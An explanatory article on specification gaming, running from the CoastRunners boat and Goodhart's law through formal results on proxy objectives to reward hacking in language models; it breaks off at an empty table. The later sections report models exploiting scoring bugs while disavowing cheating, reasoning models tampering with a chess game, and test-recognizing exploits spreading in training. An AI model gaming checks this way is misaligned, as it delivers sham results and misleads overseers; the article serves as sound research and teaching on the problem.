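# Specification gaming and what an objective function leaves out

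## What an objective function lets an optimizer see

An objective function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. In much of artificial intelligence (AI), engineers write such a rule, and a search process called an optimizer then looks for the behaviour that gets the best number. The optimizer can be a simple algorithm, a long training run or a program that plans its own actions. Because an optimizer compares outcomes only by their numbers, a feature of the world that never changes the number cannot change the choice. People usually want more than the number captures, so a system can get an excellent score while failing to do what they had in mind. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking.

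Different fields use different names for an objective function. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treat "objective function", "loss function", "cost function" and "reward function" as roughly equivalent, except that systems are designed to increase a reward and to decrease a loss or a cost. Their example is a robot that carries a mug. The designer wants the robot to move the mug to a new place within a certain time without damaging the mug or anything around it. This is the true objective, whether or not anyone can express it mathematically. The designer actually writes a proxy, perhaps a formula that rewards distance from other objects and penalizes slowness and misplacement. Rudner and Toner call the true objective the ideal specification, the proxy the design specification, and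 what the robot actually does the revealed specification. Errors can arise both in translating the objective into a formula and in getting the robot to behave as the formula specifies.

### The boat race

In 2016, OpenAI was running experiments with Universe, its software for measuring and training AI agents (programs that choose actions). One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people who play it understand that the point is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced closely enough, and they included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games.

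*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

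The learning algorithm worked correctly. The true objective was to win a race, and the proxy was points. For a person who races around the course, the two go together because the targets lie along the way. But the proxy had no term for finishing, so a boat that crossed the line and a boat on fire in a lagoon were compared only by points, and the boat in the lagoon earned more. OpenAI concluded more generally that it is often infeasible to capture exactly what we want an agent to do, so designers fall back on "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

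### Blind spots

Let P(a) be the score that the proxy gives to an outcome a, and let T(a) be the value of that outcome under the true objective. The proxy has a blind spot wherever two outcomes have the same P but different T. The optimizer then has no basis for choosing between them, however large the difference in T, and which one it ends up with depends on accidents, such as which it found first. The proxy also has a blind spot wherever P ranks two outcomes in the opposite order from T. This is worse, because the optimizer will then reliably choose the inferior outcome, as it did in the lagoon.

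When an objective scores two outcomes equally, any small advantage elsewhere will break the tie. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot whose only reward is for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. The room scores the same whether or not the vase is broken, and going around it takes slightly longer, so the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption in advance. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment is implicitly indifferent to the rest, in the sense that it ranks outcomes equally if they differ only in what it leaves out. Theorists have since proved that, in a model where features of the world compete for limited resources, optimization drives down the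 features the objective omits.

The simplest way an objective can miss something is by leaving it out, as with the vase. An objective can also measure something badly. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can close its eyes. Even an attribute that is measured correctly can be outweighed by larger quantities in the same sum, as when a slight gain to very many people outweighs a grave harm to a few. An objective may also be limited in time or scope, so that damage after the final day or outside the area does not affect the score.

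### Three senses of "seeing"

A system may have a fact in its input, represent the fact internally (for example, by predicting it), or choose by a score that depends on the fact. Only in the third case does the optimizer have a reason to act on the fact, so a better-informed agent would not necessarily have finished the boat race.

Programs that play the board game Go separate the three unusually well. Two players surround territory, and the one with more points wins, after the second player receives a fixed bonus. In *SAI a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues describe a limitation of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors. These programs maximize the probability of winning, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so a win by half a point counts as much as a win by thirty. When they are ahead, they therefore choose suboptimal moves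 and often win by a small margin. This is a blind spot for a student who wants to learn the best move from the program, but not for someone who only wants to win.

Morandin and colleagues explain that rewarding the margin of victory would make the program play worse. The search averages values over many positions, so a small chance of a huge victory could outweigh a high chance of winning by half a point. Rewarding the margin repairs the omission but lets one quantity in a sum swamp another.

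Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, found a way around this with a program called KataGo. Like its predecessors, KataGo has the board position as input. Unlike AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors, its neural network also learns to predict the final margin and the eventual owner of each point on the board. Wu added these predictions mainly to speed up learning: a bare win or loss tells the network very little about which region of the board it misjudged, while ownership gives direct feedback on that region. So KataGo represents the margin. Whether it plays for the margin is a separate setting. For a final margin x, the utility that its search tries to raise is

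u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin and then flattens out. The variable b is the width of the board, and x₀ is normally the margin that the network expects when the search begins. The weight on the margin is c, which Wu set at 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and at 0.4 afterwards. The arctangent term stays between −1 and 1 before the weighting, so with c at 0.5 any win is worth more than 0.5 and any loss less than −0.5. Every win therefore scores higher than every loss, and the flattening keeps the search from pursuing large but unlikely winning margins.

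Now set c to zero. The network could go on predicting the margin as before, and the search would still treat half a point and thirty points as equal. KataGo in fact has one output that works like this already. It predicts the opponent's next reply, which helps in training, but Wu never uses that prediction to choose a move. (Training does score the network on the accuracy of all these predictions. The score that matters for a blind spot is the one that selects the action.)

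A system may represent a fact accurately but give it no weight, so more data or a more capable model will not necessarily help. Recent language models provide looser evidence of this. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests advanced models, describes systems that exploited bugs in scoring code even though they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) includes reasoning traces in which models acknowledge the rules of a game before breaking them.

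### Specification gaming and welcome surprises

The standard definition of specification gaming comes from the DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which describes it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by then. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Picking up and placing a block is difficult, and the agent instead flipped the red block over, which put its bottom face on top. A fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but a designer could easily miss one of these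 requirements.

In March 2016, in the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a 37th move that surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put this move and the flipped block at opposite ends of one spectrum. In both cases an optimizer found a high-scoring solution that people had not thought of. AlphaGo's specified goal, winning, was what everyone wanted from it, but the arm's, a high bottom face, was not what anyone wanted. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. This seems right, and it is a problem for anyone hoping to train out the bad surprises, since a method that merely discouraged strange solutions would also discourage move 37.

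Better algorithms can make specification gaming worse because they are more likely to find an intricate solution that exploits a small error in the specification. A weak optimizer may never find that solution, so it stays closer to what the designer meant. Researchers who only want to compare learning algorithms can even take gaming as a good sign, since the agent has achieved the objective it was given.

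Krakovna and colleagues classify the boat example as an error in reward shaping, which means giving an agent intermediate rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. According to OpenAI, the points were the game's existing score, which the researchers used unchanged. The difference is small, but using a ready-made measure is probably the more common mistake outside the laboratory.

### Goodhart's law

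Economists had met this problem by 1975, when Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it, which often occur together.

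*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest type and the only unavoidable one. If the measure equals the goal plus random error, selecting the highest measured values selects partly for lucky errors, so the goal will predictably fall short of the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's range and the readings come out too low. *Causal* Goodhart happens when someone intervenes in a way that breaks the link between measure and goal. For example, a teacher can raise grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing from it. *Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with different goals. The usual example, possibly apocryphal, is the bounty on dead cobras in colonial India,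 which led people to breed cobras.

The boat fits the extremal variant best, since points presumably did track progress for boats that were racing. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the result depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If very large discrepancies are not especially rare, the highest-scoring outcomes tend to have huge discrepancies, and further optimization can make things worse.

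### When the objective is right and the learned goal is wrong

The failures described so far come from a flawed objective. But even when the objective is correct, training can produce a system that pursues a different one.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which reaching a coin earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned nothing. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. Unlike the boat, which needed a different reward, this agent needed different levels. Placing the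 coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the result.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept collecting negative rewards, although doing nothing would have earned more. Its input included its past reward, so it had evidence that the order was wrong, and its score depended on the order, but its behaviour did not change. In the paper, "goal" describes how the behaviour looks from outside and does not require the model to have desires or a stored representation of a goal.

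*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that a trained model almost never satisfies its stated objective exactly, because a finite model cannot express every function, finite data only approximate the world, and training stops short of the best solution. Most of the resulting gaps are ordinary errors, such as a misclassified image, and do not amount to a coherent wrong goal.

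In simple cases, the score shows whether the fault lies in the objective or in what the agent learned. The boat in the lagoon outscored the human players, so the fault was in how points were awarded. The agent that followed the wrong guide kept losing reward, so it had learned the wrong thing. Larger systems may have both faults. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that designers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from it.

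## What happens to the things an objective does not mention

A robot that knocks over a vase gains only a slightly shorter route. Things the objective omits fare worse when they use resources that could raise the score. A recommendation algorithm that maximizes advertising revenue has limited screen space, and any space given to a post that adds variety or thought could hold one that gets more clicks. Variety then lowers the score, so the optimizer will remove it.

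In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modeled this competition mathematically and asked when it harms the people the system is meant to serve.

### The model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. The true objective, which they call the utility function U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so the model also has a cost function C that rises with every attribute, and a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

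A person then gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and leaves the others unmentioned. The robot gradually changes the world to raise the proxy, staying within the feasible states, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The model assumes nothing about the robot's algorithm, and the robot has no hostile intentions.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if this process ends with the world in a state with the highest possible proxy score, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum.

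To prove this, suppose that the highest-scoring state left one unmentioned attribute, say the diversity of the content, slightly above its floor. Lowering diversity a little would free resources without changing the proxy score, which does not depend on diversity. The robot could then use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy does count. This would raise the score, which contradicts the assumption that it was already the highest possible. The same argument applies to every unmentioned attribute, so all of them must be at their floors when the score is highest.

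The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already described the pattern informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He considered a system that optimizes a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the system always sets the unmentioned variables to their lowest values. This stronger result depends on the assumption that every attribute draws on a shared budget. The assumption is reasonable for attributes that use screen space, money or staff time, but less obviously so for something like politeness, which may use almost none of the budget. An attribute that uses none of it is in the same position as the vase.

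*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of the model, points out that the proof also covers proxies that measure something people do not care about at all, because it never uses the true utility function. Suppose people care only about x, but the robot maximizes y because the two have usually gone together. Then x is the unmentioned attribute, and it ends at its floor. This is one way optimization can make a correlation disappear. Neth's example is a university department that maximizes its number of publications. At first this may improve its research, but time is limited, and eventually the department floods journals with variations of the same paper.

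### The recommender in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a constraint that represents users' limited attention and interface space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

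Suppose all the floors are zero and the recommender starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), with high diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 90, which leaves 10 units of slack. Suppose also that the robot maximizes the sum of the two proxy attributes, always raising them equally, and lowers the other two equally when it has to.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
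|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Slack used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| True optimum | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.68 | 2.32 | 13.4 | 18 |
| Proxy optimum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For a while the proxy works well. Optimizing it first draws on unused resources, then trades some of the plentiful diversity and well-being for scarcer revenue and engagement. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the recommender is as good as it can be, but the proxy score can still rise from 10 to 14.1.

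Most of the damage comes at the end, when gaining the last 0.8 points of proxy score lowers utility by almost 3.9 points. When diversity is down to 0.1, removing the rest frees just 0.01 of the budget, which adds about 0.0007 to revenue. Maximizing the proxy requires this trade, though no user would accept it.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plots, utility eventually falls below its starting value whichever two attributes the designers put in the proxy. With these numbers, a proxy that sums k of the four attributes ends at a utility of 10√k, which is 10 for one attribute, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four. Utility started at 18, so leaving out even one attribute makes the users worse off than they were at the start.

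### When omission is arbitrarily costly

Driving an attribute to its minimum is not always a mistake, since the attribute may matter little or its minimum may be quite acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore identify, in their Theorem 2, a condition under which leaving an attribute out of the objective is certain to be harmful.

Leaving the floors aside, the condition is that for every utility level u, the set of states within the resource limit and worth at least u is compact (here, closed and bounded). Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or brings utility below u.

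If the condition holds, then for any utility level u, however low, and any continuous, increasing proxy that leaves something out, each omitted attribute has a threshold. If the attribute's floor lies below that threshold, fully optimizing the proxy will bring true utility down to u or less. Theorem 2 also includes the converse, that if the condition fails, there is a proxy that the robot can push to its limit while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

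The main proof resembles the one for Theorem 1. By compactness, one of the feasible states worth at least u has the highest proxy score. Lowering an unmentioned attribute of that state further frees resources to increase something the proxy counts. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than any feasible state worth at least u, so it must be worth less than u. The robot can reach it as long as the floor is low enough. From then on, any feasible state with an even higher score is also worth less than u.

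The condition holds because trades eventually stop being worthwhile. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility from raising it slightly, divided by the extra resources required. Under some further technical assumptions, the condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows. Many familiar goods fit this description. For example, the tenth hour of a favourite activity is usually worth less than the first and may be harder to fit into the day.

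Neth gives a simple case in which the condition fails. The constraint is x + y ≤ 5, the true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. A unit of y uses as much of the limit as a unit of x but adds twice as much true utility, so replacing x with y always increases true utility. Maximizing the proxy therefore also maximizes true utility, even though the proxy omits x.

The recommender does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as an instance. The theorem needs a cost function that keeps falling as an attribute decreases, but the recommender's is a sum of squares, which rises as an attribute becomes more negative. Even with much lower floors, the robot would therefore leave diversity and well-being at zero, and utility would end at 14.1, so the loss is not unlimited.

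### Neth's objections

Neth accepts Theorem 1 but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. The argument uses an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, both floors are zero, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best feasible state has happiness and beauty both at about 3.32, for a total utility of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy includes only happiness, the robot reduces beauty to zero and raises happiness to about 4.25, so total utility is also about 4.25. This is a clear loss if the starting state was (3, 3), worth 6, but a small gain if it was (2, 2), worth 4.

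The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why one ends in a loss and the other in a gain. Neth attributes the gain in the second case to the lower bound on beauty. If beauty could fall to −1, the final utility would be about 3.29, and the robot would have made things worse from either starting point. Theorem 2 guarantees harm only when the lower bounds are low enough, and it does not show that real lower bounds are that low.

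Compactness is also too demanding, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than some number m, the set in the condition contains every feasible state. This set is not compact, because attributes can keep falling without the state becoming infeasible. Neth shows how odd this is by replacing x + y with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x + y)), which lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states exactly as before, and the proxy leads to the same bad corner, but compactness now fails.

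Both objections seem right. The second is perhaps a little unfair to Theorem 2, since a proof that things can become *arbitrarily* bad has to allow for unlimited badness. But people who design a school test or a recommender need to know whether there will be harm, and rarely need to know whether it is unlimited.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. Fully optimizing the proxy puts all the unmentioned attributes at their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach the best outcome.

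*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When the condition holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than if the robot had done nothing.

The recommender satisfies both conditions. Its best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), where no attribute is at its minimum. If diversity is zero, the other three attributes can yield at most 17.3, which is less than the starting 18. For happiness and beauty, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but fails at (2, 2), a difference that compactness does not capture.

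Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary, so a designer who finds that it fails cannot conclude that the proxy is safe. Suppose the recommender had started at (4, 4, 4, 4), worth 16. Actual Balance would fail, because a world with no diversity could be worth as much as 17.3, and so could a world with no well-being. The proxy would still end at 14.1, below the starting value, because it removes both diversity and well-being.

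The new conditions require less precision about utility, which matters because many people doubt that anyone can put exact numbers on the value of a whole state of the world. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Neither condition follows from the mathematics, and whether they hold depends on how much the omitted things matter.

Neth supports Minimal Balance with a heuristic argument that treats each attribute as a person bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The true utility function represents the best settlement among all of them, while the proxy represents the best settlement among only the attributes it mentions, with the rest unrepresented. Minimal Balance is then the claim that the best settlement among all of them would not leave the unrepresented with nothing. This is plausible and fits the standard mathematical theory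 of bargaining.

In Neth's version of the model, an attribute can be one person's well-being. If the proxy leaves that person out, and the person uses resources that could benefit someone the proxy includes, then Theorem 1 implies that the robot will drive the person's well-being to its minimum, even if it has no prejudice against them.

### Measuring the loss

Neth also defines two measures of the utility lost by using a proxy. The *ideal proxy loss* is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state the proxy selects. The *actual proxy loss* is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of the state the proxy selects.

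For the recommender, the ideal loss is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 and the actual loss is 18 − 14.1 = 3.9. For happiness and beauty starting from (2, 2), the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is about −0.25, which is a gain, so using the proxy is better than doing nothing but worse than using the true objective.

People use proxies partly because finding out and measuring what really matters takes a lot of resources. The ideal proxy loss is the most utility that designers should be willing to give up to optimize the true objective instead. For the recommender, that is 5.9 points. In practice nobody has the true utility function needed to calculate this loss, so the measures are mostly useful for thinking clearly about a decision and for studying toy models.

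### The long run

All these results are about the end of the process. Neth stresses that they do not give any rate, so a proxy could be useful for a day or a century before it becomes harmful. In the recommender example, the robot raised utility until the proxy reached 10, and an operator who stopped it there would have been pleased with the result. Utility can also fall from the first step. Predicting which will happen requires knowing how the particular optimizer moves.

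A more powerful optimizer presumably reaches the long-run outcome sooner. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows, using a different model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, maximizing even a proxy with very little of that information can improve on the status quo. So an objective may be helpful in a weak system but disastrous in a strong one. This is why several proposed remedies restrain the optimizer or revise the proxy during optimization.

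### Mentioning everything is not enough

Making the list of attributes in an objective longer is not enough if the added ones get too little weight. Omission is the extreme case, where the weight is zero. Suppose the recommender's proxy includes all four attributes but gives diversity and well-being a tenth of the weight of the other two. The proxy optimum is then about (7.04, 7.04, 0.70, 0.70), worth 15.5, which is better than the 14.1 that results from leaving them out but still well below the starting 18.

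In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies of this kind, which rise with every attribute that people care about but trade the attributes off differently. They prove that for any feasible state where no attribute can rise unless another falls, some proxy that includes every attribute is highest in that state. In the recommender, one such state is (10, 0, 0, 0), which has revenue and nothing else and is worth only 10.

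One example is an agent that runs a restaurant, with an objective that includes the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Even with accurate data on both, the agent may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely, depending on how the objective weighs the two. Cross and colleagues, who give this example, prove only that such proxies exist and leave open how likely training is to produce one.

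An objective can also fail by including something it should leave out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state, with a reward of −1, to reach a goal with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, it must wait a long time before trying again. People may value the intermediate state because it leads to the goal, and a designer or a learning algorithm may mistake this for a reason to reward the state itself. If the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of only M/20, and the wait is long enough, the agent maximizes the proxy reward by staying there forever. It then receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

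### When leaving something out is safe

Every real objective leaves out almost everything, so it would be useful to know when the omissions are harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) looks for a strong guarantee that the true objective will not get worse whenever the proxy improves.

They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) its expected total reward under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

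J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are *hackable* if, for some pair of policies π and π′, one function ranks π′ strictly higher and the other ranks π strictly higher. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may treat two policies as equal when one is really better, but it never reverses their order.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, in any combination. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the designer leaves out the kitchen and uses [1, 1, 0]. This proxy is unhackable. It scores cleaning both the attic and the bedroom above cleaning only one of them, and under the true reward, cleaning those two rooms is never worse than cleaning any other two.

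If the designer also leaves out the bedroom and uses [1, 0, 0], the proxy is hackable. It scores a clean attic at 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen at 0, but the owner would rather have the two clean rooms. Ignoring differences in importance can cause the same problem. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that weights them equally is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. But if the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, and the equal proxy still ranks those two rooms higher. Skalse and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that an omission is acceptable if the omitted details, taken together, matter no more than any single detail that remains.

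An unhackable proxy can still give disappointing results. A robot with the reward [1, 1, 0] has no reason to clean the kitchen and may never do so. Unhackability guarantees only that the robot will not make the house worse overall as its score improves.

### Why randomness removes the guarantee

The kitchen example depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not. If the robot can instead clean each room with some probability, its policy is stochastic. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A useful proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is therefore always hackable.

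The safe-looking proxy [1, 1, 0] shows why. If the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5, its expected proxy score is 1 and its expected true reward is 1.5. If the probability then rises to 0.51 for the attic and the bedroom but falls to 0.4 for the kitchen, the proxy score rises to 1.02 while the true reward falls to 1.42. A robot that had to either clean a whole room or leave it alone could not lose more in the kitchen than it gained in the other two rooms.

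The general argument rests on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy does this, with later occasions usually counting for less. Each policy is therefore a point in space whose coordinates are its visit counts F. The reward function is linear in these coordinates, so the policies of equal value lie on flat, parallel surfaces, like the floors of a building.

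Each of two reward functions has a surface of equal value through any policy that can be changed slightly in every direction. If the two surfaces are tilted differently, they cross, and in a wedge between them one reward rises while the other falls. A small step into the wedge gives a policy that makes the pair hackable. This can be avoided only if the surfaces coincide. The rewards then either rise together and rank all policies the same, or rise in opposite directions and are obviously hackable. Because the surfaces are flat, the relationship between the rewards near one policy is the same everywhere.

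Linearity makes the proof easy but is not essential. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same result from a more general theorem about the slopes of value functions. The theorem also covers an agent whose reward is correct but whose predictions about the world are slightly wrong. Over a rich enough set of policies, such an agent will again rank some pair in the wrong order.

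### Restricting the policies

The argument relies on arbitrarily small changes to a policy, so it fails when there are only finitely many policies. This is the case for deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, if there are finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues prove that any true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

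The method is to turn the true reward gradually into its opposite. Along the way, the order of two policies must reverse, and just before it does, they are tied. The reward function at the first such tie no longer distinguishes those two policies, but it does not yet rank any policies in the wrong order. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is of this type.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* closes a small gap in this theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. If they do, rotating the reward makes all the policies tie at once and then reverses their whole order, so there is no useful stopping point.

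The impossibility result still applies under more practical restrictions on the policies. One such restriction is to consider only policies that already score well, since training would not normally stop at a bad one. However small the permitted shortfall from the best score, the set still contains policies that can be changed slightly in every direction, so the result holds. It also holds for policies that are almost deterministic but sometimes explore. Many current systems learn by adjusting the probabilities of actions, so in practice the impossibility result is probably the more relevant one.

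### How much hackability matters

Skalse and colleagues apply the result to narrow tasks. If a robot is rewarded only for washing dishes, to avoid having to describe the rest of human values, that reward is still a proxy for everything the household wants. The pair is hackable because the proxy is neither constant nor equivalent to the full list. They suggest that a reward function must either capture broad human values or risk being hacked, and that capturing those values may be intractable.

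But they acknowledge that the definition is very strict. Two reward functions count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if the difference is tiny or no training process would ever reach those policies. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that do badly on the proxy and very well in reality, although failing to find such a policy in training is no cause for worry. A hackable proxy may therefore still work in practice, while an unhackable one is guaranteed to be safe in their sense.

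The outcome also depends on which policies training encounters. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors in a proxy reward by their effect on policy gradient, a common training method that makes better-scoring outputs more likely. Some errors help, while others do harm even though the proxy still scores the best output highest. For example, training can stall near a bad output that starts out more likely than the best one and that the proxy scores slightly above average.

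*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, gives a less demanding definition that is closer to what a designer would want to know. The proxy must first be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. It is hackable if the policy that maximizes it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is whatever people do now, this is almost the same as asking whether Neth's actual proxy loss is positive. The recommender's proxy would be hackable from a start of 18 but not from a start of 14, though it leaves out the same terms in both cases.

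## How AI systems exploit the gap between score and intention

A hackable proxy does harm only if training produces the behaviour that exploits it. This often happens with large language models, because much of their training now consists of raising an automatic score. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempts that pass more likely.

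### How training strengthens a shortcut

Suppose a model is being trained to fix a bug in some software, and its work is checked by a set of tests. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its attempts vary. In most attempts it tries to fix the bug, but in a few it does something else, such as writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers. The reward depends only on the test results, so training reinforces both approaches when they pass.

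The shortcut spreads faster on harder problems. In a simplified form of training, the model learns to imitate only the attempts that were rewarded. In a hypothetical hard problem, 98 percent of initial attempts are honest and one in twenty of these succeeds, while the other 2 percent exploit the tests and always succeed. Honest successes are then 4.9 percent of all attempts and exploits are 2 percent, so exploits make up 29 percent of what the model learns to imitate. After a second round, they make up 89 percent. On an easy problem, where honest attempts succeed 90 percent of the time, two rounds raise the share of exploits only from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

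Training cannot strengthen an exploit that the model never tries. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get models to learn the exploits by reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen models learned them very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked the models to look for exploits.

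In the last step, the habit carries over to new tasks, and how readily this happens also varies by model. When the researchers trained models directly on examples of exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over to other coding problems much more readily than the Qwen 3 models did.

Models may learn something broader from training than particular tricks. In an experiment on its alignment blog, OpenAI took copies of a model from successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The researchers trained each copy on synthetic documents about what different authorities prefer, then measured whose preferences its behaviour shifted towards. When one of the authorities was the grader, later copies shifted further towards the grader's preferences than earlier ones did. The differences between other authorities stayed small and changed comparatively little. Reinforcement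 learning had apparently made this model more responsive to whatever does the scoring, not to authority in general.

### Eight settings and four pairs of models

*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) describes an early test in which researchers told language models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, often tampered with the game by default. Earlier models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. According to Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, the study's revised figures show tampering in 88 percent of runs by OpenAI's o3, which never won a game fairly, and in 36 percent of 123 runs by the older o1-preview.

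But chess is a single task, and reasoning models differ from their predecessors in many ways besides their training in reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) addressed both problems in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings and counted an action as gaming if it scored well but neither developers nor users intended it.

| Setting | Task | What counts as gaming |
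|---|---|---|
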